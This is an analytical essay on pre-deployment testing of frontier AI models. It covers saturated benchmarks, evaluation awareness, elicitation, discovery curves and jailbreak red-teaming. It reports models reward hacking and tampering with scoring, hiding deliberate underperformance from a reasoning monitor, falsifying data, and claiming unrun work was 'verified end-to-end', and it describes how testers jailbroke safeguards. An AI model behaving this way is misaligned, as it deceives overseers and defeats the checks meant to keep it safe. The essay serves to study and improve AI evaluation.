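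Noticing a new kind of failure is different, because nobody has told the tester what to look for. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists discovering new risks as one purpose of outside testing. Its example is from GPT-4o's voice feature, where red-teamers found that the model sometimes produced unintended imitations of the user's voice. Software that checked only the words of each answer would have missed this.

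Deployment simulation is the most promising attempt to automate this kind of discovery. In the period OpenAI studied, one new kind of misbehaviour appeared, in which GPT-5.1 used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* reports that automated auditing would have caught it before release. This is encouraging, but it is a single case that OpenAI assessed in hindsight. The simulation also relies on replayed conversations, which contain only what people have already asked earlier models to do.

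In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, an article on OpenAI's alignment blog, Sheahan (2026) argues that some unknown failures inevitably appear only once people are using a model. Sheahan uses AI models to find these failures from the way users respond. This method finds them faster, but only after the decision to release the model.

The evidence for automation is much stronger now than it was when the dispute began. In November 2024, OpenAI wrote that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. It announced GPT-Red 15 months after the Financial Times reported on the testing of o3, so GPT-Red's results can't justify the schedule for o3, although they better support short schedules in 2026. OpenAI probably lost little if it used software in 2025 to replace people who were repeating known attacks. But if it also cut the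 time that experts had to explore the model freely, it had no proven automated substitute for that work.

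## When automated test results stop being informative

A company learns nothing from an overnight test if the result would have been the same whatever the model could do. This can happen when models are too capable for the test, when a model can detect that it is being tested, or when staff rely on the model to help run the test. Extra days of testing would help with some of these problems much more than with others. Where more time wouldn't help, the company needs better tests.

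### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them or rule out dangerous abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of Cybench, a set of public hacking challenges, when given 30 attempts at each task. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the model had saturated all its cybersecurity tests, although it scored only 66% on one of them, CyberGym. Its staff had also seen signs of abilities that the tests did not capture, including some they had expected only from later models.

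Saturation mattered even more in the tests of AI research. Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger safeguards for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic had designed short research tasks to rule out this ability, since a model that failed them could hardly do the whole job. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. It made a small language model train 34 times faster, when the threshold was four times. On a second set of research tasks it scored 0.61, and Anthropic could have ruled the ability out with a score below 0.60.

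Passing such a test proves much less than failing it. After a pass, the odds that a model has the dangerous ability change by a factor of

P(pass, if it has the ability) / P(pass, if it lacks the ability).

Suppose 99% of models with the ability pass a test, but only 5% of models without it do. A pass then makes the odds that a model has the ability about 20 times higher. If 95% of models without the ability also pass, a pass raises those odds by only about 4%. Running the same test for another month would not change how much a pass raises the odds.

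Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey. It asked 16 technical staff whether three months of work on scaffolding and tools would probably turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two said the model already was one. Anthropic then followed up with the five who had said yes, several of whom had given other answers that conflicted with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks. Each of the five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, and Anthropic reported the result as 0 of 16.

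It was reasonable to query inconsistent answers, but Anthropic described no similar check on the 11 people who had said no, so the follow-up could only move the result in one direction. The five also revised their views in conversation with an employer that was about to launch the model. Anthropic did expect a model over the threshold to get many yes answers from across the company, and five out of 16 may not have been enough, but it had not set a number in advance. Anthropic called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model", partly because one test score had more than doubled with a different scaffold.

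The company's fallback was to act as though Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. It prepared a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, as the policy would have required in that case, and it already had the required security in place. A company that can't tell whether a model is over a threshold can do this without finding a better test, though it takes effort.

### What companies use instead

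Anthropic had stopped relying on the automated research tasks by June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. It still published the scores for comparison, but it based its decision on how the model performed in staff's daily work and on whether AI progress was speeding up. It concluded that the model was not close to replacing its researchers and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

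Anthropic had also changed the criterion in its policy to whether models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers, or had dramatically accelerated AI progress, which is a much higher bar than replacing one beginner. The new evidence also takes longer to gather than a test score, and extra days do improve it, because staff have to use the model on real work for long enough to see where it fails.

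Before launching GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI replaced the two saturated tests it had used to identify "High" cybersecurity ability. One replacement, SRE-Bench, tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges within four attempts the first time OpenAI used SRE-Bench in a system card.

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses known security flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model had learned about some of those flaws in training. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI built a new version from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after the model's knowledge cutoff. That version will presumably need replacing once later models have trained on those disclosures.

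Scores on new tests are also hard to interpret. OpenAI introduced three new tests of biological design for Astra and acknowledged that setting thresholds for them was difficult. It chose provisional thresholds after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored below all three, but how reassuring that is depends on how good the experts' guesses about the thresholds were.

Some of the more informative tests take a long time to run. OpenAI's security experts had Astra attack a real, well-protected web browser without their guidance, using up to 64 subagents. Astra took 29 hours to break into a version that lacked some of the usual protections and another 12 hours to break into the official release, so stopping the test after a day would have missed both results.

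Other tests are quicker. For Mythos 5, the strongest sign that the model might help develop new biological weapons came from a harmless 16-hour exercise. Anthropic paired each of six biologists with a specialist in using language models and asked each pair to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three pairs with general biologists beat all three pairs with plant disease specialists, which suggests that the model made up for the missing expertise, although six pairs are a small sample. The exercise could fit into a week of testing if someone had designed it and recruited the biologists and graders beforehand.

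Extra days before launch can't make a saturated test informative again. OpenAI has acknowledged that building a replacement can take a lot of time and labour. The shortage of time may therefore be in the months between models, and a longer final testing period would not necessarily fix it.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test can get a good score that reveals little about how it will behave in use. OpenAI has written that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests.

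Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, measured models' awareness of being tested in two main ways. They used an AI model to search other models' reasoning and answers for remarks about being tested, and people reviewed the remarks it flagged. This measures how often awareness comes up unprompted. They also showed models a pair of transcripts and asked which came from a test, or asked about a single transcript. These questions measure how well a model can spot a test when it tries.

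The researchers wanted to know whether a model working as a research assistant at an AI company would sabotage safety research. They started with the auditing tool Petri, but its simulations often looked fake. So they studied how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, handled its tools and requests, and built a simulation that worked the same way.

When Souly and colleagues ran ordinary coding tasks through this simulation, models could barely distinguish the transcripts from real ones. The best model, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

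The sabotage scenarios were still easy to recognise as tests because of the tasks themselves. Models often pointed to their high stakes and sensitive subject. A more realistic simulation can't easily fix that, because companies probably don't yet give models many such tasks in real life. If they did, models might suspect that those tasks were tests too, and the test would then be a fair guide to how they behave in real use. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, but cautioned that a model might attempt it only when confident of getting away with it.

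Awareness of being tested had become more common by the time OpenAI tested Astra. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. After OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had shown awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the 53% difference across all tasks. This is good evidence that the awareness Astra expressed doesn't explain its better behaviour.

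Astra may also have recognised tests without mentioning it. UK AISI estimated that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve maths problems that take people about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* suggests one way that models might learn to leave such thoughts out of their written reasoning. Anthropic accidentally penalised its models Mythos and Opus 4.7 during training for some of what they wrote in their reasoning, which may have taught them to make their reasoning look good.

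This doubt applies to one of Astra's most impressive results. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the setup was contrived, that Astra reasoned about its grading in about half the runs, and that it may have done so in others without saying so. OpenAI fairly distinguishes between knowing that a task is a test and knowing that the target is a trap, but a model that knows it is being tested has a reason to behave well even if it hasn't spotted the trap.

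Test awareness can also make bad behaviour harder to interpret. In UK AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. Its attacks on open-source projects would be less worrying if it attacked only targets it correctly believed to be fake. But UK AISI pointed out that other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before breaking rules in real incidents. UK AISI was still running experiments to settle the question when OpenAI published the results, so more time before launch would have helped in this case.

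Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that had decided not to assess Opus 4.6, had three days to test Astra. In one test, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra also expressed awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how much reasoning it did. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

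Apollo gave two reasons for this: Astra's awareness of being tested and the short testing period. Transformer, a news site that covers AI, quoted the conclusion but left out the second reason. Both reasons matter. After 10,000 runs, Apollo would have gained little from another week of the same test, but it could have used the week to try scenarios that Astra was less likely to recognise.

The most practical remedy so far is to build tests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that replaying real conversations produced rates of test awareness much closer to those in actual use than traditional tests did. Anthropic has tried repeating some behaviour tests while suppressing the activity inside the model that represents being tested. Both are better testing methods, and a company that has them ready can use them even in a short testing period.

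### When the model helps to run its own tests

Opus 4.6 helped to repair its own test software "under time pressure". Anthropic thought the risk was small, partly because of results that may have come from that same software, which would make the reasoning circular. It also believed that its current training practices were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals. This second reason avoids the circularity, but it is a belief about training in general, and anyone who already trusted it would have less need for the tests.

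Finding no evidence of such goals is also less reassuring if models can hide what they are doing. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that this was deliberate. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught Astra on fewer than 11% of the questions it got wrong on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch such behaviour reliably. This means that a lack of evidence will become less reassuring as models improve, but it is no reason to suspect Opus 4.6 of cheating, since Astra is a later model from a different company and was following instructions.

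A model can also spoil a test by accident, which neither of Anthropic's reasons covers. In a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished Mythos 5, Anthropic found 41 cases in which the model stated an unchecked guess as fact. In another 16, it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. When one user asked it to rebuild a revenue report, the model called the result "verified end-to-end" without having run it, and the report failed as soon as the user tried it. A similar mistake in test software could be much harder to notice, because the software might still produce a believable score. Anthropic used Claude to find these cases, so the counts depend on the same model family that was being checked.

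However, refusing a model's help could leave more mistakes in place. While testing Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried using Claude to compare results across models. Claude found that Opus 4.6 had broken the rules in parts of a programming test. Staff had found the same problem in Opus 4.5 only by reading transcripts themselves.

Extra days would help more here than with a saturated test, because time pressure was part of the problem. Staff could read the model's changes to the code, then rerun a sample of tests on software the model had not changed and compare the scores. But Anthropic also called its growing reliance on models a "structural" challenge, and a longer schedule alone would probably not reverse that trend. The company could finish the test software before the new model is available, or have an older model make the repairs, though the older model would probably miss more bugs and someone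 would still have to check its work.

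## Why finding out what a model can do takes time

When a model fails a test of a dangerous ability, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found out how to get it to perform. A success is easier to interpret, because a model that completes a task without cheating can do it. To find out which failures show a real lack of ability, testers try to draw out the model's best performance. This work is called elicitation, and critics of short testing say it is slow.

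A low score can understate what a model can do. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), which tested AI agents in engineering software, a model called Flash-Next passed only 1 of 48 runs on construction tasks. It had used up its limit of 115,000 output tokens, the small chunks of text that models produce, before writing anything. After the researchers doubled the limit, it passed 32 of 62 runs.

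Raising the token limit doesn't always improve a model's score. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that often ran out of tokens on hacking challenges but would have solved hardly any more of them with a much higher limit, so its low score probably reflected its ability. Testers can't tell whether the limit is lowering a model's score until they change it and rerun the test.

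### Sorting the failures

METR (2024) set out a process for elicitation in its guidelines for testers. The testers train the model in basics such as following instructions and using tools, and give it the best scaffold they have. Then they work through a loop:

1. Run the model on a set of practice tasks and read the transcripts of its failures.
2. Sort the failures into spurious failures, real failures and trade-offs.
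3. Fix the spurious failures, and try to reduce the others by improving the scaffold or training the model further.
4. Run the tasks again. Stop when no spurious failures remain and the team has dealt with every major type of failure, or at least the five most important.
5. Run the model on a separate set of tasks, correct any spurious failures there, and let the other failures stand.

A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. For example, a bug may cut off the instructions, or the model may submit an answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left. A real failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model gets a difficult technical idea wrong. A trade-off failure has a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but telling it to hurry could cause mistakes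 on other tasks.

METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do all this within a month. It had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, and it called its recommendations "informed and reasoned guesses", so the month is a rough estimate from 2024.

The time a team needs also depends on how close the model is to a capability threshold. Suppose a model passes 30 of 100 tasks, and the testers think that 50 of its 70 failures may be fixable and the other 20 reflect real limits. With better elicitation, it could score anywhere from 30 to 80. If the threshold is 50, the testers need more rounds of elicitation to find out whether the model crosses it. If the threshold is 90, they can stop, because even a score of 80 would fall short. Companies therefore have a good case for brief elicitation when a model is far below a threshold, but a much weaker one when it may be close.

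### o1-preview, o3 and GPT-4

METR could not find an upper limit to what o1-preview, one of OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering, could do. OpenAI (2024) reported in its system card that METR received the model on 3 September 2024 and stopped testing on 9 September, three days before launch. METR had received an early version on 26 August.

With a basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than models already available to the public. It struggled to use tools and to respond to the results. METR then adapted the scaffold, partly by having the model choose among several options at each step, and o1-preview roughly matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model METR had tested. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so METR could not have perfected the scaffold on an older model beforehand.

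Even after these changes, METR thought only a small proportion of the remaining failures reflected fundamental limits of the model. Some of the others might have been hard to fix, but a small amount of work had just raised the scores substantially, which is good evidence that the testers had stopped too early.

METR had two to three weeks with o3 the following April, and still expected more elicitation to raise the scores. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it had used only "simple agent scaffolds". Even with these, METR found o3 more capable than any other public model, and further ahead than past trends had led it to expect. METR didn't think its results showed a significant catastrophic risk, but it said robust assurances of safety might have to account for known gaps in elicitation.

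As part of its work on o3, METR read transcripts to look for cheating. In one task, the model had to make a program run faster, and in 5 of 24 attempts it successfully tampered with the scoring instead. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that staff first checked suspiciously high scores. They then read every run for three groups of tasks and found far more cheating, because many attempts to cheat had failed. A failed attempt to cheat can look like inability, although the model might have completed the task honestly.

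One of GPT-4's testers told the Financial Times that it took two months to find some of the model's dangerous capabilities, the longest delay in the public accounts. If that is right, a week of the same testing would have missed them. But the remark doesn't explain the delay. The testers may have needed two months to learn how to use the model, or nobody may have looked for those capabilities until then. If nobody had looked, a test suite that now covers them could find them on the first day. The remark is good evidence that people can be slow to learn what a new kind of model can do, but it doesn't show that every later model needs two months of testing.

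### How far better elicitation raises scores

In one of Anthropic's tests, whether Claude Opus 4.6 passed the threshold depended on the scaffold. The model had to speed up kernels, small programs that do the heavy calculation in AI systems. Anthropic had set the threshold at a 300-fold speedup, which it equated with 40 hours of work by a human expert. Opus 4.6 achieved 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, more than twice its result with the standard one, which must therefore have been below 214-fold. Testers who used only the standard scaffold would have put the model under the threshold.

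Anthropic took this as a sign that its tools, more than Opus 4.6's fundamental abilities, were limiting the score. Other changes made little difference. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, a prompt telling the model to use its tools more and write its own tests raised its score only from 80.8% to 81.4%. High scores need checking too, because a model can break the rules, as Opus 4.6 did in parts of a kernel test.

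Controlled studies show a similar range. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on 139 questions from a test of general assistants, with three scaffolds and three attempts at each question. One scaffold had the model alternate between reasoning and acting in a simple loop, another had it write a plan first, and the third split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by about six.

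Before collecting the data, Starace predicted that the choice of scaffold would matter less for stronger models, but the results did not support this. However, the simple loop had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain part of the gap. A software defect also made some of Opus 4.7's runs crash. When Starace counted those runs as wrong answers, the gap shrank from 28 points to 14, which hid half of the effect the study was meant to measure.

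Some evidence suggests that the gap narrows as models improve. In figures collected by *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% on a coding test, depending on the scaffold, while the newer Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. But the newer models had less room to improve and were tested with fewer scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a harder coding test with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code.

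Token budgets can matter as much as scaffolds. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), a study led by UK AISI, gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five tests. It also let the models submit more than one answer and summarise earlier work when they ran short of space.

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
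|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (computing tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the computing and programming tests were small partly because their usual budgets were already large. That doesn't explain HealthBench, where scores hardly changed even with about 600 times as many tokens. The FrontierMath figure is rough because the researchers used only 12 problems.

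McFadyen and colleagues also compared ten models on hacking challenges, and all ten were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. Newer models generally made better use of large token budgets, so a company that tests every model with the same budget may underestimate each new model by more than the last.

In half of the runs on the main tests, models got automatic feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. The higher figure is probably the better guide to tasks like hacking, where an attacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked.

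Raising a token budget takes little staff time, although testers still have to wait for each long run to finish. Tuning a scaffold takes more staff time. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of engineers' time tuning scaffolds for two models in its research on time horizons, and less on the others. Tests of how safely a model behaves may need less tuning. Starace cites a large study of six frontier models by Gringras (2026), which found that scaffolds had little effect on measured safety when the test format stayed the same.

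### Training a model for misuse

Some abilities may appear only after further training, so testers can fine-tune a model on data related to a dangerous task. This shows what a determined actor with the same access could get the model to do. According to METR, someone could get that access if the company publishes the model, a thief steals it, or an employee modifies it.

Millions of ordinary customers can try prompts and tools that the testers never thought of, but they can't freely fine-tune a model that stays on the company's computers. Fine-tuning gives the testers an advantage over these customers, so a low score after fine-tuning is more reassuring than one without it.

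Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that a model is holding back. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports that this worked on models that researchers had trained to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. According to the study, abilities may be easier to bring out in these models than in one that underperforms because of goals it developed in training. The underperforming models also all came from one base model, so the result may not carry over to others.

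In 2025, critics said OpenAI had run these tests only on older models. OpenAI defended its right to choose its methods, replying that no agreed standard required the tests. But that doesn't show how o1 or o3-mini would perform after fine-tuning, which The Decoder pointed out was still unclear.

The o1 system card makes the criticism less clear-cut. OpenAI wrote that it had tried to bring out dangerous abilities with prompting, scaffolding and "custom model training" where relevant. It also tested versions of o1 without the extra safety training that the public versions received. But the description is too general to show that OpenAI trained o1 on data about biological weapons, the kind of test its critics had in mind.

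In 2026, Anthropic used a similar approach for Opus 4.6, testing helpful-only versions and refining its prompts by studying the model's failures. But testing a helpful-only version can't show what a model could learn from specialised data.

Skipping a fine-tuning test is corner-cutting if the result could have changed the company's assessment. OpenAI judged that o3 was below its "High" threshold for biological and chemical ability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A fine-tuning test might have overturned that judgement, and the case for running one was strongest in the area where o3 came closest to the threshold.

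### Leaving the work to AI agents

AI agents can now do much of the elicitation loop overnight, including running the tasks, reading the transcripts, sorting the failures and editing the scaffold. In 2024, METR expected that people without specialist knowledge could recognise many spurious failures, and that GPT-4 could learn to spot them accurately.

Anthropic's testing of Opus 4.6 provides some evidence that this works. Anthropic had Claude compare results across models, and Claude found grading errors, problems with the format of submissions, and the rule-breaking in the kernel test. It also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes kept working after it had a good solution and introduced bugs late in the run. Testers need to catch such mistakes because they lower a model's score without showing that it lacks the ability. But Anthropic gave examples rather than a success rate, so it is hard to tell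 how many Claude missed. Letting a model help with its own tests also carries risks.

Agents have more trouble when a task needs a new approach. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that train other models, which is close to what a fine-tuning test requires. Using more tokens improved results on easier tests, though most of the improvement came early. On a hard mathematics test, agents solved only one more problem with about 14 million extra tokens, which could have been chance. They spent the extra effort refining their initial strategy. An agent like this could save a team a lot of time on known faults but might never think of the kind of scaffold that doubled Opus 4.6's score.

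A company can partly get around this by keeping several scaffolds ready and running them all at once. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends using more than one because model rankings can differ between scaffolds, and on one web-browsing test they had little in common. Running scaffolds in parallel saves time without skipping any work, but METR's experience with o1-preview suggests that a new kind of model may need a scaffold nobody has built yet.

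METR's guidelines suggest a way to check whether faster elicitation is good enough, by having another team try to beat the score afterwards. Suppose agents spend two days on a model, and then human specialists spend a month on it. If the specialists can hardly raise the score, the company has good evidence that two days were enough for that model. None of these studies made that comparison, so there is better evidence that agents speed up elicitation than that they do it as well as people.

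## How quickly further testing stops finding new problems

The companies' case for short testing assumes that testers find most serious problems early, so extra days would add little. One way to check this is to plot a discovery curve, the running total of different problems found as testing goes on. If the curve soon flattens, that would support the companies over their critics.

### Two shapes of discovery curve

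Suppose a model has 100 problems, all equally easy to find. The number that testers can expect to have found after *t* weeks is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)),

where *a* is the total number of problems and *b* is the rate at which testers find each one. With *a* = 100 and *b* = 0.5 per week, they find 39 problems by the end of week 1, 63 by week 2, 86 by week 4 and 98 by week 8. The eighth week alone turns up about one.

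In practice, some problems appear in the first hour of testing, while others appear only once in a million conversations. If enough problems are rare, the curve has a long tail, so discoveries slow down but never stop. In a simple version of this pattern, each doubling of testing time reveals another 12 problems.

| Weeks of testing | Found if the curve flattens | Found if it has a long tail |
|---|---|---|
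| 1 | 39 | 39 |
| 2 | 63 | 51 |
| 4 | 86 | 63 |
| 8 | 98 | 75 |
| 16 | 100 | 87 |

Testers can find 12 problems between weeks 4 and 8 whether the curve of new discoveries then flattens or has a long tail. After week 8, only two problems are left if the curve flattens, but testers will find another 12 over the next eight weeks if it has a long tail. A team that looks only at its recent finds therefore can't tell whether it has nearly finished.

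Even on the curve that flattens, a week of testing is too short, because 61 of the 100 problems remain unfound. A week would be enough only if the testers worked faster. If software made them ten times as fast, *b* would be 5 per week and they would find 99 problems in the first week. So the claim that extra days find little depends heavily on how good the automation is.

The same is true with a long tail of problems. Extending testing from one week to 26 doubles its length about 4.7 times, which would turn up about 56 more problems. Software that did 26 weeks of searching in one week would also find them, provided it could find the same kinds of problems as the people it replaced.

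### Bugs in ordinary software

Much of the evidence on discovery curves comes from fuzzing, in which software feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed more than four years of computing time spent on almost 300 open-source programs. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer could find the same bugs in half the time, but each additional new bug took exponentially more machines, or exponentially more time on the same machines.

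Böhme and Falk attribute this pattern to a mix of a few very common bugs and a great many very rare ones. The pattern would not hold if all bugs were equally easy to find. In one set of programs with known security flaws, the fuzzer found one flaw within 20 seconds in all 20 of its runs. It never found two of the others, although the runs lasted up to six hours.

These results suggest that a company with enough computing power can recheck a model for known problems very quickly, but that finding unknown ones will still be expensive.

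Diminishing returns are also a weaker reason to stop when testing has been short. If each doubling of testing time finds about the same number of new problems, a company that has tested for one week can find the next batch in one more week, while a company that has tested for six months needs another six months.

The exact amount of computing needed to find new bugs may depend on the tool. *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that well-coordinated machines sped up testing by more than their number alone would explain, which may cast doubt on Böhme and Falk's law.

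*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) followed 878 open-source projects through about 1.12 million short fuzzing sessions, usually one a day. Fuzzing found bugs in 36% of projects in the first session and 20% in the second. The share had dropped below 5% by the 26th session, then stayed around 2% for more than 2,000 further sessions.

Many of the bugs in this tail probably came from new code. The projects kept changing during the study, and Shirai and colleagues cite earlier research that traced 77% of such bugs to recent changes. An AI company can keep a model fixed while people test it, so late testing could find fewer new problems than it did in these projects.

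Whether it is worth searching for the rare problems that remain depends on how much work it takes to find each one. *Raise or Check?* (2026) simulated several ways of allocating extra fuzzing sessions. One used 35,925 sessions to find 209 vulnerabilities, or about 172 sessions for each. The most efficient needed about 92 sessions per vulnerability and the least efficient about 680. At ten minutes a session, which is typical for this kind of fuzzing, 172 sessions take about 29 hours of computing. That is easy to justify if it finds a serious flaw, but the same search would be much harder to justify if an expert had to do it by hand.

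### Estimating what is left

Testers can use the problems they have already found to estimate how likely they are to find more. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed the method from ecologists, who use the rare species in a sample to estimate how much they have missed. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next probe finds something new ≈ problems seen exactly once / number of probes.

A probe is a single test, such as one attempted attack. If testers have run 2,000 probes and seen 12 problems exactly once, the chance that the next probe finds a new problem is about 12/2,000, or 0.6%, so they can expect about one new problem in the next 167 probes. This is because when many problems have come up only once, there are probably others that haven't come up yet. If every problem has come up repeatedly, the testers have probably seen most of what their methods can find.

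Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on a program that handles images and estimated how often further inputs would reveal something new. The fuzzer found no crashes, so Böhme counted the different paths that inputs took through the code. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had come up exactly once, which gave an estimate that about seven in a million further inputs would find a new path. After 24 hours, the estimate was below one in a million, and the fuzzer had covered about 98% of the paths it could reach. Six more days added only about two percentage points. In some cases, then, new discoveries do become rare, and a company with figures like these would have a good reason to stop testing.

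The time since the last discovery was a poor measure of how rare new discoveries had become. At 12 hours, the fuzzer had gone 18 minutes without finding a new path. At 24 hours, it had found one 31 seconds earlier, even though new paths had become about ten times rarer. A company that stops testing after two days without finding a new problem could easily be misled in the same way.

The Good-Turing estimate covers only what the same testers or tools would find if they kept working the same way, but both fuzzers and people change their approach as they learn. Ten minutes into Böhme's run, the fuzzer had exercised 70.5% of the program's code, and a related forecast was that it would reach 71.7% five minutes later. It reached 83.3% because it had adapted its search.

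Human red-teamers can also distort the estimate by repeating attacks that work. This leaves fewer problems they have seen only once, so the remaining risk looks smaller than it is. The estimate also depends on what counts as a different problem. For example, a team that files every failure under "jailbreak" will soon have no problems it has seen only once.

When testers have found no failures, the Good-Turing estimate is zero, which is too optimistic. The rule of three gives an upper limit instead. If a failure has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1% at 95% confidence, which would mean 10,000 failures over ten million uses.

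The true rate may be far lower, but 3,000 trials can't show that. To bring the limit down to one in a million, testers would need three million trials without a failure. Software might run that many in days, but people would take impractically long. More computing power is therefore much more useful than more weeks of testing for finding rare failures that a program can recognise.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. OpenAI added a similar caution to GPT-6 Astra's system card six days after publishing it, saying that finding no failures in its tests of whether Astra obeys restrictions did not establish that the model would obey every restriction in other settings.

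### Counting attempts and hours

Testers can draw something like a discovery curve for attacks on AI models by measuring how often attacks succeed within different numbers of attempts. Gray Swan's success rates within 15 attempts were 8.5% for Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, those rates would rise to about 45% and 88% within 100 attempts. But if attacks nearly always worked in a few scenarios and never worked in the rest, the rates would hardly rise.

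A single number isn't enough to distinguish between these possibilities. OpenAI also charted the success rates within one, ten and 15 attempts, which gives some idea of how fast they were still rising. On a different benchmark, Gray Swan tested Claude Mythos 5 with up to 100 attempts.

Hours of testing are harder to interpret. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that testers in an outside bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, had found no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours. A universal jailbreak is one technique that gets a model to answer a whole class of forbidden requests.

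The details in the model's system card are less impressive. Anthropic estimated the 1,000 hours from about 100,000 attempts, or 36 seconds per attempt. Those attempts were on Claude Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not on Fable 5, and produced two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. Fable 5 itself received 2,000 attempts in a private contest, and none succeeded.

By the rule of three, each of those private attempts could still have had up to a 0.15% chance of working. At that rate, another 2,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of including at least one success. Contestants also lacked the access to automate their attacks heavily, and they could not rewind a conversation after the safeguards blocked it. Anthropic acknowledged these limits and let its own automated attacker rewind conversations, as real attackers could.

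UK AISI's red-teamers took only a few hours to get Fable 5 to answer single-message requests about cyberattacks. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a complete one. They were still improving the technique when Anthropic released the model.

UK AISI warned that these times do not measure how robust Fable 5's safeguards are compared with other models', partly because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. But its testers made progress with each extra period of testing, so their discovery curve had not flattened by the launch. The number of expert hours needed for a first success, such as the six UK AISI took to jailbreak GPT-5.5, is more informative than the total hours spent without one.

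Other firms' results show how much the value of an hour of testing can vary. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get past the safeguards on a ransomware task and failed. Trajectory Labs exploited a flaw in the Firefox browser using Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards. It took five days to adapt an approach it had developed on an earlier version.

Anthropic expected Fable 5's safeguards to hold for several days against top experts, but didn't claim that the model had no universal jailbreaks. It wanted any that remained to be slow and costly enough for the company to catch them before anyone used them at scale. This is a sensible aim, since no amount of testing is likely to show that a model has none. Days of expert work would be the right evidence that the safeguards meet this aim, but the 1,000 hours came mostly from quick attempts by members of the public on another model.

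### Forecasting failures too rare to see

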